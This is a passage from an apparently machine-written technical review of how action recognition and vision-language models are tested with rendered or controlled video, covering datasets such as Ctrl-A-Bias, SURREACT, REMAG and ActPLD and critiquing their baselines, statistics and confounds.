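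These scores call for caution. Qwen3.6-Plus drafted the questions and graded the free descriptions, but was also one of the models tested. Three experts were supposed to check every item, yet Cao and colleagues put the total annotation effort at about 50 person-minutes. Playing all 992 clips once would take nearly three hours, so either the figure is a mistake or the checking was much lighter than the paper suggests. Light checking matters because such labels can be unreliable. In their own pilot study, three specialists in human motion answered 150 questions from an older benchmark and agreed with the official answers only 53% of the time on average, while a purpose-built model agreed 58% of the time.

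Other recent tests use filmed people and also find large gaps. *HumanMoveVQA* (Gera, Sardari and colleagues, 2026) asked where a person had walked and which way they had turned. Gemini 3 Flash scored 14.3 on a scale adjusted for guessing, while an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters reached 43.0 after training on such questions. This is some evidence that Cho and colleagues' fine-tuning failed because it used too little data. *Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?* (Monte e Freitas, Henriques and colleagues, 2026) asked models how well people performed exercises, dives and figure skating, without training the models on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro did only slightly better than chance, and neither worked examples nor skeleton position data helped consistently. *SOMA* (2026), which has 1,632 questions about body movement in first-person video, also reports a gap between models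 and people.

The test most similar to mime comes from *Investigating Multimodal Informativity under Different Partner Visibility Conditions in Video-Mediated Dialogue* (2026), in which a model had to work out from a speaker's gesture which of 16 odd-shaped objects the speaker was describing. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL was right 6.12% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Adding the gesture to a transcript of the speech did not improve accuracy, which was 12.80% with the gesture and 12.85% without it. The model is small, and the task is hard because the objects have no familiar use for a gesture to imitate.

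These results suggest that models from the first half of 2026 were still weak at reading movement. But none of these newer tests changes the background while keeping the movement the same, so they don't show whether these models still depend on scenery as heavily as the six in MIME did. That dependence may not fade as scores rise. In the few-shot results, GPT-4o Mini's accuracy on blank backgrounds rose by 32 points, but the gap between its accuracy on aligned and misaligned backgrounds widened from 29 points to 42.

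## The Ctrl-A-Bias dataset: the same movement rendered with seven skin tones

Băltărețu and colleagues built Ctrl-A-Bias, a dataset in which a digital character repeats exactly the same movement with seven different skin textures. Action recognition models sometimes assigned different labels to the same movement when the skin texture changed. One model labelled a cartwheel correctly when the character had light skin, but labelled it "capoeira", an Afro-Brazilian martial art, when the character had darker skin. In another clip, the label changed from "jumpstyle dancing" to "juggling soccer ball".

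The first change looks like a racial stereotype, but the second doesn't fit any obvious one. The models may treat some groups differently, or their labels may change easily whenever anything in the picture does.

### Turning BEDLAM from training to testing

The rendering software comes from the BEDLAM project. Black, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *BEDLAM*, asked whether rendered video alone could train a model to estimate a person's pose and body shape. They combined 271 body shapes, 100 skin textures, 111 outfits and 2,311 movements from AMASS. On a benchmark of filmed people, a model trained on rendered images had an average joint error of 72.0 mm, compared with 73.9 mm for the same design trained on real images. (Both started from a network that had already learned from real photographs.)

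This result shows that pose models can apply what they learn from rendered bodies to real ones. It does not show that they can apply what they learn from real bodies to rendered ones, which Ctrl-A-Bias relies on, because a model trained only on real footage has had no chance to learn to ignore the artificial look of rendered figures.

BEDLAM's skin textures come from Meshcapade, which sorts them into seven categories: African, Asian, Hispanic, Indian, Middle Eastern, South East Asian and white. Băltărețu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels simplify identity. They are also ethnic categories rather than measured skin tones. Băltărețu's master's thesis, *Are we SMPLy biased?* (2025), which contains an earlier version of the paper, explains that the software picks a texture at random within each category. The categories have between three (Hispanic) and twelve (Asian) textures for each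 sex. Switching categories therefore replaces the whole artist-painted body texture, which may change details such as the eyebrows as well as the skin colour.

All the tested models were trained on Kinetics-400, which has about 306,000 filmed clips in 400 action classes. The team used a language model to match the labels of the recorded movements to Kinetics labels with similar meanings, and chose 20 actions. They made ten base clips for each action, each with a random body and outfit. When an action had too few recordings, they reused a movement with different clothing textures, so the 200 base clips contain fewer than 200 independent movements. Rendering each base clip in all 42 combinations of skin tone, camera and background gives 8,400 videos.

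The actions include golf, drinking, dribbling and hugging, but every clip shows one person alone and BEDLAM has no interaction with objects, so many of the clips are in effect mimed. Most AMASS recordings also lack finger movement. Black and colleagues added hand movements from another dataset, but they say these do not match the meaning of the body movement. This mismatch hardly matters for training a pose model, but it could make drinking difficult to recognise.

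### Choosing the camera and background

In a pilot for the project, Băltărețu trained a small network to distinguish bouncing cubes from orbiting ones, using only red and blue cubes. It got 70% right on new videos with those colours and 30% on copies in which some cubes were green. The copies differed only in colour, so colour must have caused the drop. Performance rose sharply after Băltărețu restricted the cameras to a single plane, which suggested that varied viewpoints had been the main problem. The network may have relied more on colour because it had not learned to recognise the movements from many angles.

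For Ctrl-A-Bias, the team first varied the camera and background with a single skin. The near camera, about one metre away, showed the character from the waist up, and the far camera, about six metres away, showed the whole body. Models recognised cartwheels, jogging and yoga less accurately close up, where the limbs leave the frame. They recognised drinking and crying more accurately close up because the small movements take up more of the picture.

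The backgrounds were panoramic photographs of an autumn park, a grey city square and a bright stadium. Accuracy on jogging and cartwheels was similar against all three, but accuracy on golf and celebrating varied widely. Against the autumn park, models tended to choose a few labels, such as golf, whatever the character was doing. The published comparison of backgrounds is rough because it covers only 13 of the 20 actions and gives only the best score among the five models for each action and background. A best score that stays similar across backgrounds could hide large changes in the other four models' scores.

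The team then fixed one camera distance and one background for each action, choosing those with the highest average accuracy across models. Their reason was that a model that can't recognise an action gives nearly random labels, which would swamp any effect of skin tone. The choice made a large difference to accuracy:

| Model | Best settings | Worst settings |
|---|---|---|
| TC-CLIP | 38% | 6% |
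| MViT | 12% | 1% |
| SlowFast | 10% | 1% |
| X3D | 7% | 0% |
| Slow | 4% | 1% |

Băltărețu and colleagues dropped two models, X3D and Slow, as near random. The thesis puts chance at 1 in 400, or 0.25%, but even Slow's 4% is sixteen times that. A more useful baseline is 5%, which a model would score by giving every clip the same label, provided that label is one of the 20 actions. By this standard, X3D and Slow do seem to recognise very little. But SlowFast, which stayed in the study, scored only three percentage points more than X3D, a difference of six clips if each score comes from 200 clips.

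The team tested only two preliminary factors because rendering took 30 to 36 hours in total and running the five models took another six. Much of the work may have been manual, since Băltărețu describes the setup in Unreal Engine as tedious. The effects of lighting, the speed of the action and the number of people remain untested.

### Measuring how often the label changes

With the camera and background fixed, the team gave each movement the other six skins and calculated the divergence rate for every pair. Let $y_i^{s}$ be the label that a model gives to movement $i$ with skin $s$. For $N$ movements, the divergence rate between skins $s_1$ and $s_2$ is

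$$D(s_1,s_2)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,y_i^{s_1}\neq y_i^{s_2}\,\big]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. Here is an invented example with five movements and three skins:

| Movement | Skin A | Skin B | Skin C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartwheel | cartwheeling | capoeira | capoeira |
| Jog | jogging | jogging | jogging |
| Golf swing | golf | golf | golf |
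| Squat | squat | squat | squat |
| Drink | clapping | crying | clapping |

The labels for skins A and B differ on the cartwheel and the drink, so $D(A,B)=2/5=40\%$. The other two pairs each have a divergence rate of 20%. Accuracy is 80% with skin A and 60% with B or C. The divergence rate cannot show which skin the model handles worse, because it would be the same if the skins were swapped.

Researchers have used similar measures for still images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced a "flip probability" for image classifiers. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) uses an "instance flip rate" for VLMs, along with the share of images for which the model's answer changes under at least one alteration. In the invented example, the average divergence rate is 27%, but 40% of the movements get a different label for at least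 one skin tone. With seven skin tones, the gap between these two figures could be much larger.

TC-CLIP, which extends CLIP to video, had the highest accuracy and also the highest divergence rate for every pair of skins. Băltărețu and colleagues suggest that higher accuracy may reduce fairness if a model achieves part of it by relying on appearance. Three models are too few to establish this trade-off, and the pattern could have a simpler cause. A model that labelled every clip "golf" would have a divergence rate of zero. MViT and SlowFast mislabelled about nine in ten clips even with the best settings, and their labels may have changed less with the skin because they depended less on the character's appearance and movement in general. Counting how many different labels each model used would help test this explanation.

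### Correcting for 21 comparisons

Seven skins form $7 \times 6 / 2 = 21$ pairs. The team tested whether any pair changed the models' labels significantly more often than the others did, which would point to a problem with particular skin tones. Several pairs had p-values below 0.05. But with so many tests, some are likely to pass that threshold by luck. If the tests were independent and no real differences existed, the probability of at least one false alarm would be

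$$1-0.95^{21}\approx 0.66$$

The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which for 21 tests gives $0.05/21\approx 0.0024$. Multiplying each p-value by 21 and keeping the threshold at 0.05 has the same effect, so a p-value of 0.01 becomes 0.21 and is no longer significant.

After the correction, nearly all the significant differences disappeared. Băltărețu and colleagues conclude that the models were sensitive to skin tone but showed no significant bias between particular pairs. This is a fair summary, although "nearly all" implies that some differences remained significant. The conclusion also conflicts with the paper's abstract, which reports "evidence of systematic errors across groups".

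The lack of significant differences is weak evidence that the models treat all groups alike. Suppose one pair of skins changes the label on 20% of 200 movements and another pair on 30%. If the two rates came from separate samples, the p-value would be about 0.02, which is above the corrected threshold. The second rate would have to reach about 33% for the difference to be significant. The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than necessary here because the tests overlap, with each skin appearing in six pairs.

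Băltărețu and colleagues point out that poor realism could also have hidden a bias. Black and colleagues say that BEDLAM's skins lack fine detail and realistic reflectance, and Tesch and colleagues note that most of its figures have no hair. A model's associations with real people may not carry over fully to such figures.

A more basic problem is that comparing pairs with one another misses any effect they share. If switching between any two skins changed a quarter of the model's labels, no pair would stand out, even though the model would be highly sensitive to skin texture. Comparing accuracy across the seven skins would be a better way to find a bias against a group. Cochran's Q test could do this with one test per model instead of 21, because it extends McNemar's test to more than two versions of the same clips. A significant result would then justify looking for the skins responsible.

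### How the choice of settings affects the result

Fixing the most favourable camera and background for each action could make models look less sensitive to skin tone than they are. Suppose the autumn park gave the highest accuracy for golf. The park led models to answer "golf" whatever the movement, so their answer would probably stay correct whatever the skin tone. Against the city square, the same models might rely more on the character, so skin tone could matter more. The opposite could also happen, since a model choosing between several weak candidates may change its label after any small alteration. The direction of the effect probably differs between actions.

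The selection also favours the skin the team used to choose the settings. Suppose a model's true accuracy on an action is 40% in all six combinations of camera and background. With ten clips in each and independent results, the best of the six would show about 60% accuracy on average by chance. If a new skin changed labels at random, without any bias against a group, accuracy would fall back towards 40% and the first skin would appear to have an advantage. The real distortion should be smaller, because the same ten movements appear in every combination and the team averaged accuracy over five models. It affects comparisons of accuracy more than divergence rates.

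Ctrl-A-Bias already contains the videos needed to investigate these effects. The procedure Băltărețu and colleagues describe requires 1,200 videos to choose the settings (200 clips in six combinations of camera and background) and another 1,200 to add the other six skin tones in the chosen settings. The remaining 6,000 show those skin tones in the other combinations. Divergence rates for these videos would show whether the effect of skin tone depends on the camera or background.

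### Would a different shirt change as many labels?

The published results also lack a baseline showing how many labels change after a harmless alteration, such as changing a shirt from blue to green. If a new skin tone changes 25% of the labels and a new shirt color also changes 25%, the model is unstable in general, not especially sensitive to skin tone. If the shirt color changes only 5%, most of the effect is due to skin tone.

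*Compared to What?* (2026) makes this argument about language models. It proposes that researchers who change a detail in a question, such as a person's gender, should compare how much the answers change with how much they change after harmless rewording. To check that the method can still detect real effects, the paper includes a change that should alter the answer. With that change, an 8-billion-parameter model's answers changed 87% of the time, 84 percentage points more than the rewording baseline.

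Băltărețu had planned to study clothing, partly out of concern that a model might label someone in a hoodie as committing a robbery. But identifying typical clothes in the training videos and matching them to BEDLAM's outfits proved too complex. For a much simpler baseline, the team could have changed only a garment's colour, since BEDLAM has between 5 and 27 colour and pattern variations for each outfit. Another option is to replace one skin texture with another from the same category, which would show how many changes come from the particular texture rather than the category.

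Clothing can bias a model's predictions. *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* (2022) tested action recognition models on videos in which the still appearance of the foreground suggested one action and its movement suggested another. All the models relied to some extent on the still appearance, including some trained to ignore backgrounds. A martial arts uniform, for example, is real evidence about the action, so a baseline should use plain clothes whose colour has no link to any of the 20 actions.

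Evidence from pose estimation suggests that clothes could matter at least as much as skin tone. Kister, Sárándi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Pose Estimators Ready for the Open World?*, introduced STAGE, a toolkit that generates pairs of still images with the same pose and one changed attribute. They tested software that estimates the 3D positions of a person's joints, and counted a pose as degraded if its largest joint error grew by more than 50 mm after the change. Unlike the divergence rate, this measure counts only changes for the worse.

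Across the nine pose estimators tested, changing protected attributes such as ethnicity, age and gender degraded an average of 10% of poses. Changing the pattern or texture of the clothes degraded 17%, and changing the garment degraded 20%. Both clothing changes degraded more poses than the protected attributes did for every estimator. Gender had more effect than the other protected attributes, so the figure for ethnicity alone may be below 10%. The estimator most sensitive to protected attributes, at 16%, was trained only on rendered images, mostly from BEDLAM, even though these images have a wide range of skin textures.

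These figures don't transfer directly to action recognition, where a longer coat may hide a joint without making the action harder to recognise. STAGE's image generator can also alter details that the text prompt did not mention, which can only raise the share of degraded poses. Băltărețu and colleagues chose rendering over generated video to avoid such unintended changes. The same software could test shirt colour while keeping the pose, camera and background identical, and the divergence rate could be compared directly with the rates for skin tone.

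## The SURREACT and REMAG datasets: rendered training videos and robustness to camera angle

MIME and Ctrl-A-Bias change one factor in the test clips and keep the model fixed. Researchers can instead change one factor in the training clips, train a separate model on each version, and test all the models on the same filmed clips. Both are ablations, which here means experiments that remove or change one factor to see how performance changes.

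Let $F$ be a set of filmed training clips and $R(k)$ a set of clips rendered from camera angle $k$. Let $A(D)$ be the accuracy, on filmed test clips, of a model trained on the clips $D$. The effect of rendering the extra clips from angle $k_1$ instead of $k_0$ is

$$T = A(F\cup R(k_1)) - A(F\cup R(k_0))$$

This comparison tests two models on the same clips, whereas the earlier formula for $\Delta$ compares one model's results on two versions of each clip. Because the test clips here are real footage, the rendering can affect only what the models learn.

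Camera angle suits this approach because changing the angle can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. It hardly affected scores on MIME, but the models tested there already had low accuracy. NTU RGB+D is a benchmark of 60 actions filmed by three synchronised cameras. A network trained only on its front views was tested on people who were not in the training videos, and it recognised 86.9% of their actions from the front but 53.6% from the side. Filming every action from every direction is expensive, whereas rendering another angle takes only computing time.

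The networks in SURREACT and REMAG date from 2018 to 2021, so their scores are outdated, but the comparisons between training sets are still informative.

### SURREACT: eight camera angles from one filmed clip

*Synthetic Humans for Action Recognition from Unseen Viewpoints* (Varol, Laptev and colleagues, 2021) built SURREACT from the training videos of action-recognition benchmarks. These videos are already labelled with the benchmarks' actions, for which motion-capture collections rarely have clean labels. Software estimates the person's joint angles in each frame. Blender then applies the movement to a digital body with random proportions and clothes, and renders it under random lighting from eight directions 45 degrees apart. Each rendered clip keeps the label of the original video.

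The estimated movement is rough. The team smoothed out some of the jitter and discarded the depth estimates. A person alone in a clip stays in the middle of the frame even when walking or jumping, because the estimated path across the frame was so noisy that including it lowered accuracy.

For the main test, the network learned from front views of some people and had to recognise other people's actions from three angles:

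| Training clips | Front | 45° | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filmed from the front | 86.9% | 74.5% | 53.6% |
| Rendered from eight angles | 58.1% | 52.8% | 45.3% |
| Both of these | 89.7% | 82.0% | 69.0% |
| Filmed from all three angles | 89.4% | 89.4% | 87.8% |

Adding rendered clips raised accuracy on side views by 15.4 percentage points, a little under half the 34.2-point gain from adding filmed clips from the other two angles. On UESTC, a benchmark of 40 actions filmed from eight directions, average accuracy on views from unseen directions rose from 49.4% to 66.4%.

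There is good evidence that the new angles caused most of the gain, although the rendered clips also add new bodies and clothes. When Varol and colleagues added only clips rendered from the front, the improvement became inconsistent. The eight-angle model did not train on more clips than the front-only model, because each pass through the data used as many rendered clips as filmed ones.

The training angle doesn't have to match the test angle exactly. In a smaller experiment with only rendered training clips, a network trained on side views scored 23.2% on filmed side views, while one trained at 45 degrees to either side scored 26.8%. Perhaps the 45-degree clips show more of the body. Training on all eight angles gave 38.8%, although that set also had at least four times as many clips.

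### Backgrounds, bodies and movements

Varol and colleagues ran similar ablations of other rendering choices, again with only rendered training clips. These are some of the results on filmed clips:

| Rendered training clips | Front | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Random photographs of other places behind the person | 39.1% | 32.5% |
| Random NTU backgrounds | 42.7% | 34.3% |
| One fixed NTU background per clip | 48.3% | 38.8% |

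Using backgrounds from the target benchmark improved results by two to four points. The larger gain from fixed backgrounds is harder to interpret, because replacing a background during training left unnatural edges around the person.

Backgrounds mattered more for ordinary internet video. The network scored 26.2% when trained on one filmed clip for each of 15 Kinetics actions. Adding videos of rendered people in front of still photographs gave 26.3%, but using unrelated real videos as the backgrounds gave 32.7%. Varol and colleagues warn that this result depends on which 15 clips they chose.

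More varied movement helped far more than more varied appearance. With ten movements per action, the team rendered each movement with six random combinations of body, clothes and lighting instead of one, but accuracy on side views rose only from 25.2% to 26.2%. Using 60 different movements per action, with the same number of clips, raised it to 38.8%. The team also created variety artificially by shifting the joint angles by a small random amount. Keeping the shift constant throughout a clip gave 31.5%, whereas changing it in every frame made the body shake and lowered accuracy to 21.4%.

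Adding SURREACT's rendered clips to the filmed front views raised side-view accuracy from 48.1% to 66.3% on object-related actions, even though SURREACT does not render objects, and from 58.3% to 71.2% on the rest. The network could presumably learn about the objects from the filmed clips and about the new angles from the rendered ones.

### REMAG: separating the renderer from the movement

Results with SURREACT improved when the movement was varied, which leaves open how accurate the movement needs to be. Varol and colleagues gained about two points on side views by switching to better motion-estimation software. *Exploring the Impact of Rendering Method and Motion Quality on Model Performance* (Panev, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes REMAG, which compares estimated movement with motion capture and also compares two ways of rendering the movement.

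The team first filmed 24 people on a grass field, in a parking lot and on a tennis court. Each person performed five gestures, such as waving and shaking a fist, and six actions with objects, such as carrying a shovel and talking on a phone. Two cameras stood on tripods while a drone circled overhead at a radius of about 15 metres. Participants clapped above their heads at the start so that the team could synchronise the three recordings.

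For the synthetic versions, the team recorded 26 people with motion capture and filmed 15 of them indoors. Software reconstructed a second set of movements from the indoor videos. In the standard graphics version, Blender rendered digital characters in models of the three outdoor places. The neural version used Liquid Warping GAN, a network that generates images of a character in new poses from pictures of its front and back. Panev and colleagues placed these images over the same rendered backgrounds and objects, so the two versions should differ only in how the person looks.

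They then trained SlowFast on each version and tested it on real footage. For the five gestures, with 15 people in each training set, the average accuracies over three groups of test participants were:

| Training video | Ground cameras | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Filmed | 80.3% | 76.5% |
| Standard graphics, motion capture | 69.3% | 65.6% |
| Standard graphics, reconstructed movement | 69.5% | 56.6% |
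| Neural rendering, motion capture | 67.7% | 61.4% |
| Neural rendering, reconstructed movement | 67.9% | 57.8% |

The source of the movement made no difference for videos filmed from the ground. For drone videos, motion capture added 9.0 points with standard graphics and 3.6 with neural rendering, probably because software that reconstructs a body from ordinary video has to guess depth. A depth error, such as an arm that reaches too far towards the camera, is hard to see from the front but clear from above.

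The paper's conclusion that motion quality matters more than rendering quality therefore applies only to the drone view. Even there, changing the renderer also changed the reconstructed movement, because the team used a program called VIBE for standard graphics and one called SPIN for neural rendering. This may be why standard graphics did better than neural rendering when the movement came from motion capture but slightly worse when it was reconstructed.

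The full set of eleven activities, all with motion capture, gives a clearer comparison of renderers:

| Training video | Ground cameras | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Filmed | 83.3% | 79.3% |
| Standard graphics | 76.9% | 68.7% |
| Neural rendering | 71.1% | 64.0% |

Training on standard graphics gave higher accuracy than training on neural rendering for every test group and both views. The paper's summary puts synthetic training at 4–8% less accurate than real training, but that range fits only standard graphics seen from the ground. In the drone view, standard graphics scored 9 to 12 points below real training, and neural rendering scored 12 to 17 points below it across the two views. The rendered training set was about 17 times as large as the filmed one, but the filmed clips had the advantage of coming from the same places and cameras as the test clips.

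Rendered video was most useful when real footage was scarce. With only five filmed people in the training set, SlowFast scored 69.0% on drone footage. Pre-training on video rendered with standard graphics before fine-tuning on those five people raised this to 78.4%, close to the 79.3% from training on all 21 filmed people. With ten filmed people, the same method reached 80.7%, better than either the full filmed set or rendered video alone. The gain was much smaller on footage from the ground cameras, where pre-training raised accuracy with ten filmed people from 82.1% to 83.2%.

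### Did rendered aerial video make models more robust?

Panev and colleagues also report that a model trained on rendered aerial video was more robust to a change of camera angle than one trained on real aerial video. These are the results for eleven activities and standard graphics:

| Training video | Tested on drone footage | Tested on ground footage |
|---|---|---|
| Filmed by drone | 79.3% | 69.8% |
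| Rendered from the drone's view | 68.7% | 69.9% |

When the view changed from aerial to ground, the model trained on filmed video lost 9.5 points, while the model trained on rendered video gained 1.2. But both recognised about 70% of actions from the ground, so the second model looks more robust only because it did worse on the aerial view. When the team used only the five gestures, training on real aerial video was clearly better on ground footage, at 73.7% against 65.3% for rendered video.

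Training on aerial video transferred better than training on ground video, whether the video was real or rendered. A model trained on real ground footage scored only 51.0% on drone footage. The circling drone films people from all sides, while the ground cameras film them from the front, so the better transfer from aerial video agrees with SURREACT's finding that a wider range of angles helps.

### Indoor and outdoor training scenes in NOVAction23

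For lighting and background, the closest comparison comes from *NOVAction23* (2024), a dataset of 25,415 rendered clips of 20 actions. The team trained networks on different parts of it, always using 8,000 clips, and tested them on filmed NTU clips and 100 YouTube videos:

| Training clips | NTU | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 rendered indoors | 14% | 21% |
| 8,000 rendered outdoors | 14% | 36% |
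| 4,000 of each | 13% | 21% |
| 8,000 filmed (NTU) | 41% | 26% |
| 4,000 filmed, 4,000 rendered indoors | 32% | 16% |
| 4,000 filmed, 4,000 rendered outdoors | 36% | 33% |

The team credits the more realistic outdoor lighting for the higher YouTube scores, but the outdoor scenes also have different backgrounds, which could also explain the scores. The half-and-half set did no better on YouTube than the indoor set, which is puzzling too. With only 100 test videos, a score near 30% has a standard error of almost five points. The team's software can render the same street at noon and at night, which would better separate the effect of lighting from that of background.

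Much of the difficulty with rendered clips seems to come from their appearance. A network trained on the pixels of all the rendered clips scored 35% on the YouTube videos, while one trained and tested only on estimated joint positions scored 74%. On NTU, however, the same change raised accuracy only from 17% to 21%.

### Changing the training video or the test video

Testing a model on side views reveals a weakness, but a training ablation is needed to show whether adding side views to the training data corrects it. The result also applies directly to real footage, which avoids the objection that rendered test clips look unlike the videos the model was trained on.

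Varol and colleagues provide some evidence of how serious that objection is. Their network, trained on filmed front views, scored only 18.1% on a small rendered test set covering all eight angles. Unfamiliar angles explain only part of this low score, since the same network scored 53.6% on filmed side views. In the opposite direction, a network trained on an earlier version of the rendered clips scored 54.0% on filmed front views. Ctrl-A-Bias has better graphics than SURREACT, but the switch from filmed to rendered people may partly explain the low scores there too.

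A test ablation, however, can show what a particular finished model depends on, even when the developer keeps the training data secret, as with the closed VLMs tested on MIME. It also needs no retraining. Two training runs on the same clips can produce different models, so researchers have to repeat the runs to check whether a small difference in results between training sets is due to chance. Testing a fixed model with fixed settings avoids this variation.

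The two methods can produce different results for the same factor without contradicting each other. In SURREACT, extra variety in bodies, clothes and lighting barely improved accuracy, but a model may be sensitive to clothes even if training on more of them doesn't improve its average accuracy.

A failed training ablation is especially hard to interpret. If adding rendered side views had not helped, poor graphics or jittery movement could have been the cause, rather than the angle. Researchers also have to decide what to keep constant. The NOVAction23 team fixed the total number of clips, so adding rendered clips meant removing filmed ones, and accuracy on NTU fell. Varol and colleagues added rendered clips while keeping all their filmed ones, which is closer to how developers would use rendered data.

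### Rendered and pose-transferred training video since 2025

Two members of the REMAG team and a colleague returned to its data in *Curriculum-Based Strategies for Efficient Cross-Domain Action Recognition* (Kim, Wu and Hodgins, 2026). They combined real ground footage with rendered aerial video and tested on real drone footage. Averaged over two groups of test participants, the accuracies were:

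| Training video | SlowFast | MViTv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real ground | 42.6% | 60.8% |
| Rendered aerial | 52.8% | 61.7% |
| Both together | 58.6% | 71.4% |
| Rendered aerial, then real ground | 61.2% | 71.7% |
| Real aerial | 65.8% | 72.7% |

For MViTv2, the newer model, the combination almost closed the gap with real aerial training. This result supports SURREACT's main finding more directly than the original REMAG experiments did. But Kim, Wu and Hodgins did not add rendered ground video as a control, so some of the gain may come from the extra clips rather than the aerial angle. They also note that the results are probably better than they would be elsewhere, because the training and test footage have matching locations.

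Both models did better when trained on rendered video first and real video second than in the reverse order. Varol and colleagues had found something similar. Their network scored 66.2% on side views when trained on rendered clips and then on filmed ones, compared with 59.9% when trained on filmed clips and then on both. Mixing the two from the start gave 67.1%.

Pose transfer, which applies the movement in one video to the appearance of another person, is more realistic than using a standard digital character. In *Synthetic Human Action Video Data Generation with Pose Transfer* (Knapp and Bohacek, 2025), volunteers filmed themselves turning around slowly, and software built a movable 3D likeness of each one. Knapp and Bohacek applied movements from 80 filmed clips to 15 of these likenesses and used three background images for each combination, producing 3,600 videos of 16 actions.

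Adding the new videos raised SlowFast's accuracy from 38.4% to 55.6% on Toyota Smarthome, a set of everyday actions filmed in homes, and from 26.8% to 36.3% on NTU. A ResNet model's accuracy on NTU rose from 8.7% to 43.0%. These gains probably overstate the value of new people and backgrounds. The combined training set had twice as many clips as the filmed one, so the same number of passes through the data gave the models twice as much training. The ResNet model had also barely learned anything from the filmed clips, since its 8.7% accuracy was close to the 6.3% expected from guessing. A fairer control would have used the same number of transferred clips with the original people and places.

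The study's "one-shot" results have a similar problem. Adding up to 200 transferred clips to one filmed clip per action raised accuracy on Toyota Smarthome from below chance to 21%. But the transferred clips for each action came from five filmed movements, with 45 clips made from each, so a model trained on 200 of them had learned from all five movements, not just one.

By contrast, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Video Generation in Enhancing Data-Limited Action Understanding*, generated training clips directly from text, without a 3D body or recorded movement. These clips raised the accuracy of TC-CLIP, the most accurate model in the Ctrl-A-Bias study, from 56.0% to 61.0% on HMDB-51 without any filmed clips from that benchmark. The generated videos tended to be simple and repetitive, so the team added descriptions of suitable people and places to the prompts. This may help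 training, but it links each action to its usual setting, which a controlled dataset tries to avoid.

Researchers have also scaled up rendered training data for motion estimation. *FlowHMR* (2026) used about 3,000 hours of rendered video made from 650 hours of movement, with varied cameras and appearances. It excluded recordings with sliding feet or implausible joint speeds so that the model would not learn those errors. This fits REMAG's finding that poor movement can lower accuracy, although *FlowHMR* estimates how a body moves rather than naming actions.

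*The TIME Machine* (Skackauskas, Hao and Sevilla-Lara, 2026) suggests that the movement need not be human. Its model was trained only on the paths of points in simulations of colliding objects. It matched much larger video models at distinguishing real actions that depend on movement, such as opening and closing, with up to 10,000 times less training video. The paper concludes that the domain gap is surprisingly small for movement. But software converts real videos into moving points before they reach the model, so the model is never exposed to the difference in appearance between rendered and filmed people.

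## Point-light and appearance-free videos: recognising actions from movement alone

MIME removes the objects and the setting but keeps the body visible. A point-light display removes the body too, leaving only a dot at each main joint. In 1973 the psychologist Gunnar Johansson attached small light bulbs to actors' joints and filmed the actors moving in the dark. Ten or twelve dots were enough to give viewers a vivid impression of a person walking, running or dancing. The dots form no recognisable figure until they move, as the online demonstration *Biological Motion* shows.

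*Creating stimuli for the study of biological-motion perception* describes how to make point-light displays with motion capture and animation software instead of light bulbs. One recording can then produce both a point-light version and a version with a full body.

### ActPLD: three choices and a few dots

*Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) tests six VLMs on such displays. Its benchmark, ActPLD, has 158 single-person clips, all from Carnegie Mellon University's motion-capture database, and 70 clips of two people interacting. The actions range from boxing and jumping jacks to unscrewing a bottle cap.

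For each clip, a model chose from three labels, so random guessing would be 33.3% accurate. The two wrong labels came from a pool of about 60, which excluded any close in meaning to the correct one. Each model did this twice, once for the action and once for the intention behind it. In a second task, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the models' descriptions of the clips and judged whether each fitted the correct label. A description could count as fitting without naming the action, for example by mentioning flapping arms for the chicken dance.

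These are the percentages of right answers, averaged over action and intention:

| Model | One person, choices | One person, description | Two people, choices | Two people, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 41.1 | 34.8 | 30.7 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o | 40.8 | 39.6 | 35.7 | 42.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 38.9 | 29.8 | 30.0 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5 | 38.6 | 32.0 | 37.1 | 42.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.8 | 32.3 | 32.1 | 27.1 |
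| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.1 | 39.6 | 44.9 | 55.0 |

People chose the right label for 93.3% of single-person clips and about 97% of social ones.

The paper's headline scores for single-person clips, about 34–41%, are averages over the two tasks, but the 33.3% chance level applies only to the multiple-choice task, where the models did barely better than guessing. With 158 clips, a guesser's score has a standard error of about 3.8 points, and only three of the twelve separate scores (six models, two questions) are more than two standard errors above chance. On the social clips, only one score is that far above chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's two single-person scores are below 33.3%, even though Kadambi and colleagues write that all the models beat chance.

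They also conclude that models handled social clips better overall, but this is true only of the descriptions, where the average rose from 34.7% to 39.2%. In multiple choice, it fell from 37.6% to 35.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained most on the descriptions, but it also graded them, so a different grader would be a useful check. The right baseline for the descriptions is also uncertain. Guessing would score about a third if the models could see the three options while writing, but a third would be a respectable score if they couldn't.

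### How much movement is in eight frames?

The models did not receive whole clips. Kadambi and colleagues gave them eight consecutive frames from the middle, each 128 by 128 pixels, and tried a different part of the clip if the answer was uninformative. The paper gives no frame rate, but the time from the first frame to the last is seven intervals, or $7/f$ seconds at $f$ frames per second:

| Frames per second | Time covered |
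|---|---|
| 24 | 0.29 s |
| 30 | 0.23 s |
| 60 | 0.12 s |
| 120 (common in motion capture) | 0.06 s |

Two walking steps take about a second, so even at 30 frames per second, the eight frames given to the model cover less than a quarter of that cycle. Movement between frames is also tiny. If the figure is 100 pixels tall, a hand moving at one metre per second shifts by about two pixels per frame at 30 frames per second, and by half a pixel at 120. For Gemini, the team combined the eight frames into one still image, arranged in two rows or two columns of four.

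Two people provided the human baseline, each judging 30 clips of each kind. That is a small sample, but 56 of their 60 answers on the single-person clips were right, far more than the 20 expected from guessing. The bigger problem is that they seem to have watched much more of each clip than the models did. One of them described a figure "sitting and then standing and then sitting back down", which nobody can do in a quarter of a second. Kadambi and colleagues mention that too few frames may leave too little information, but they present this as a limit of current models, when in ActPLD it came from how the team prepared the clips.

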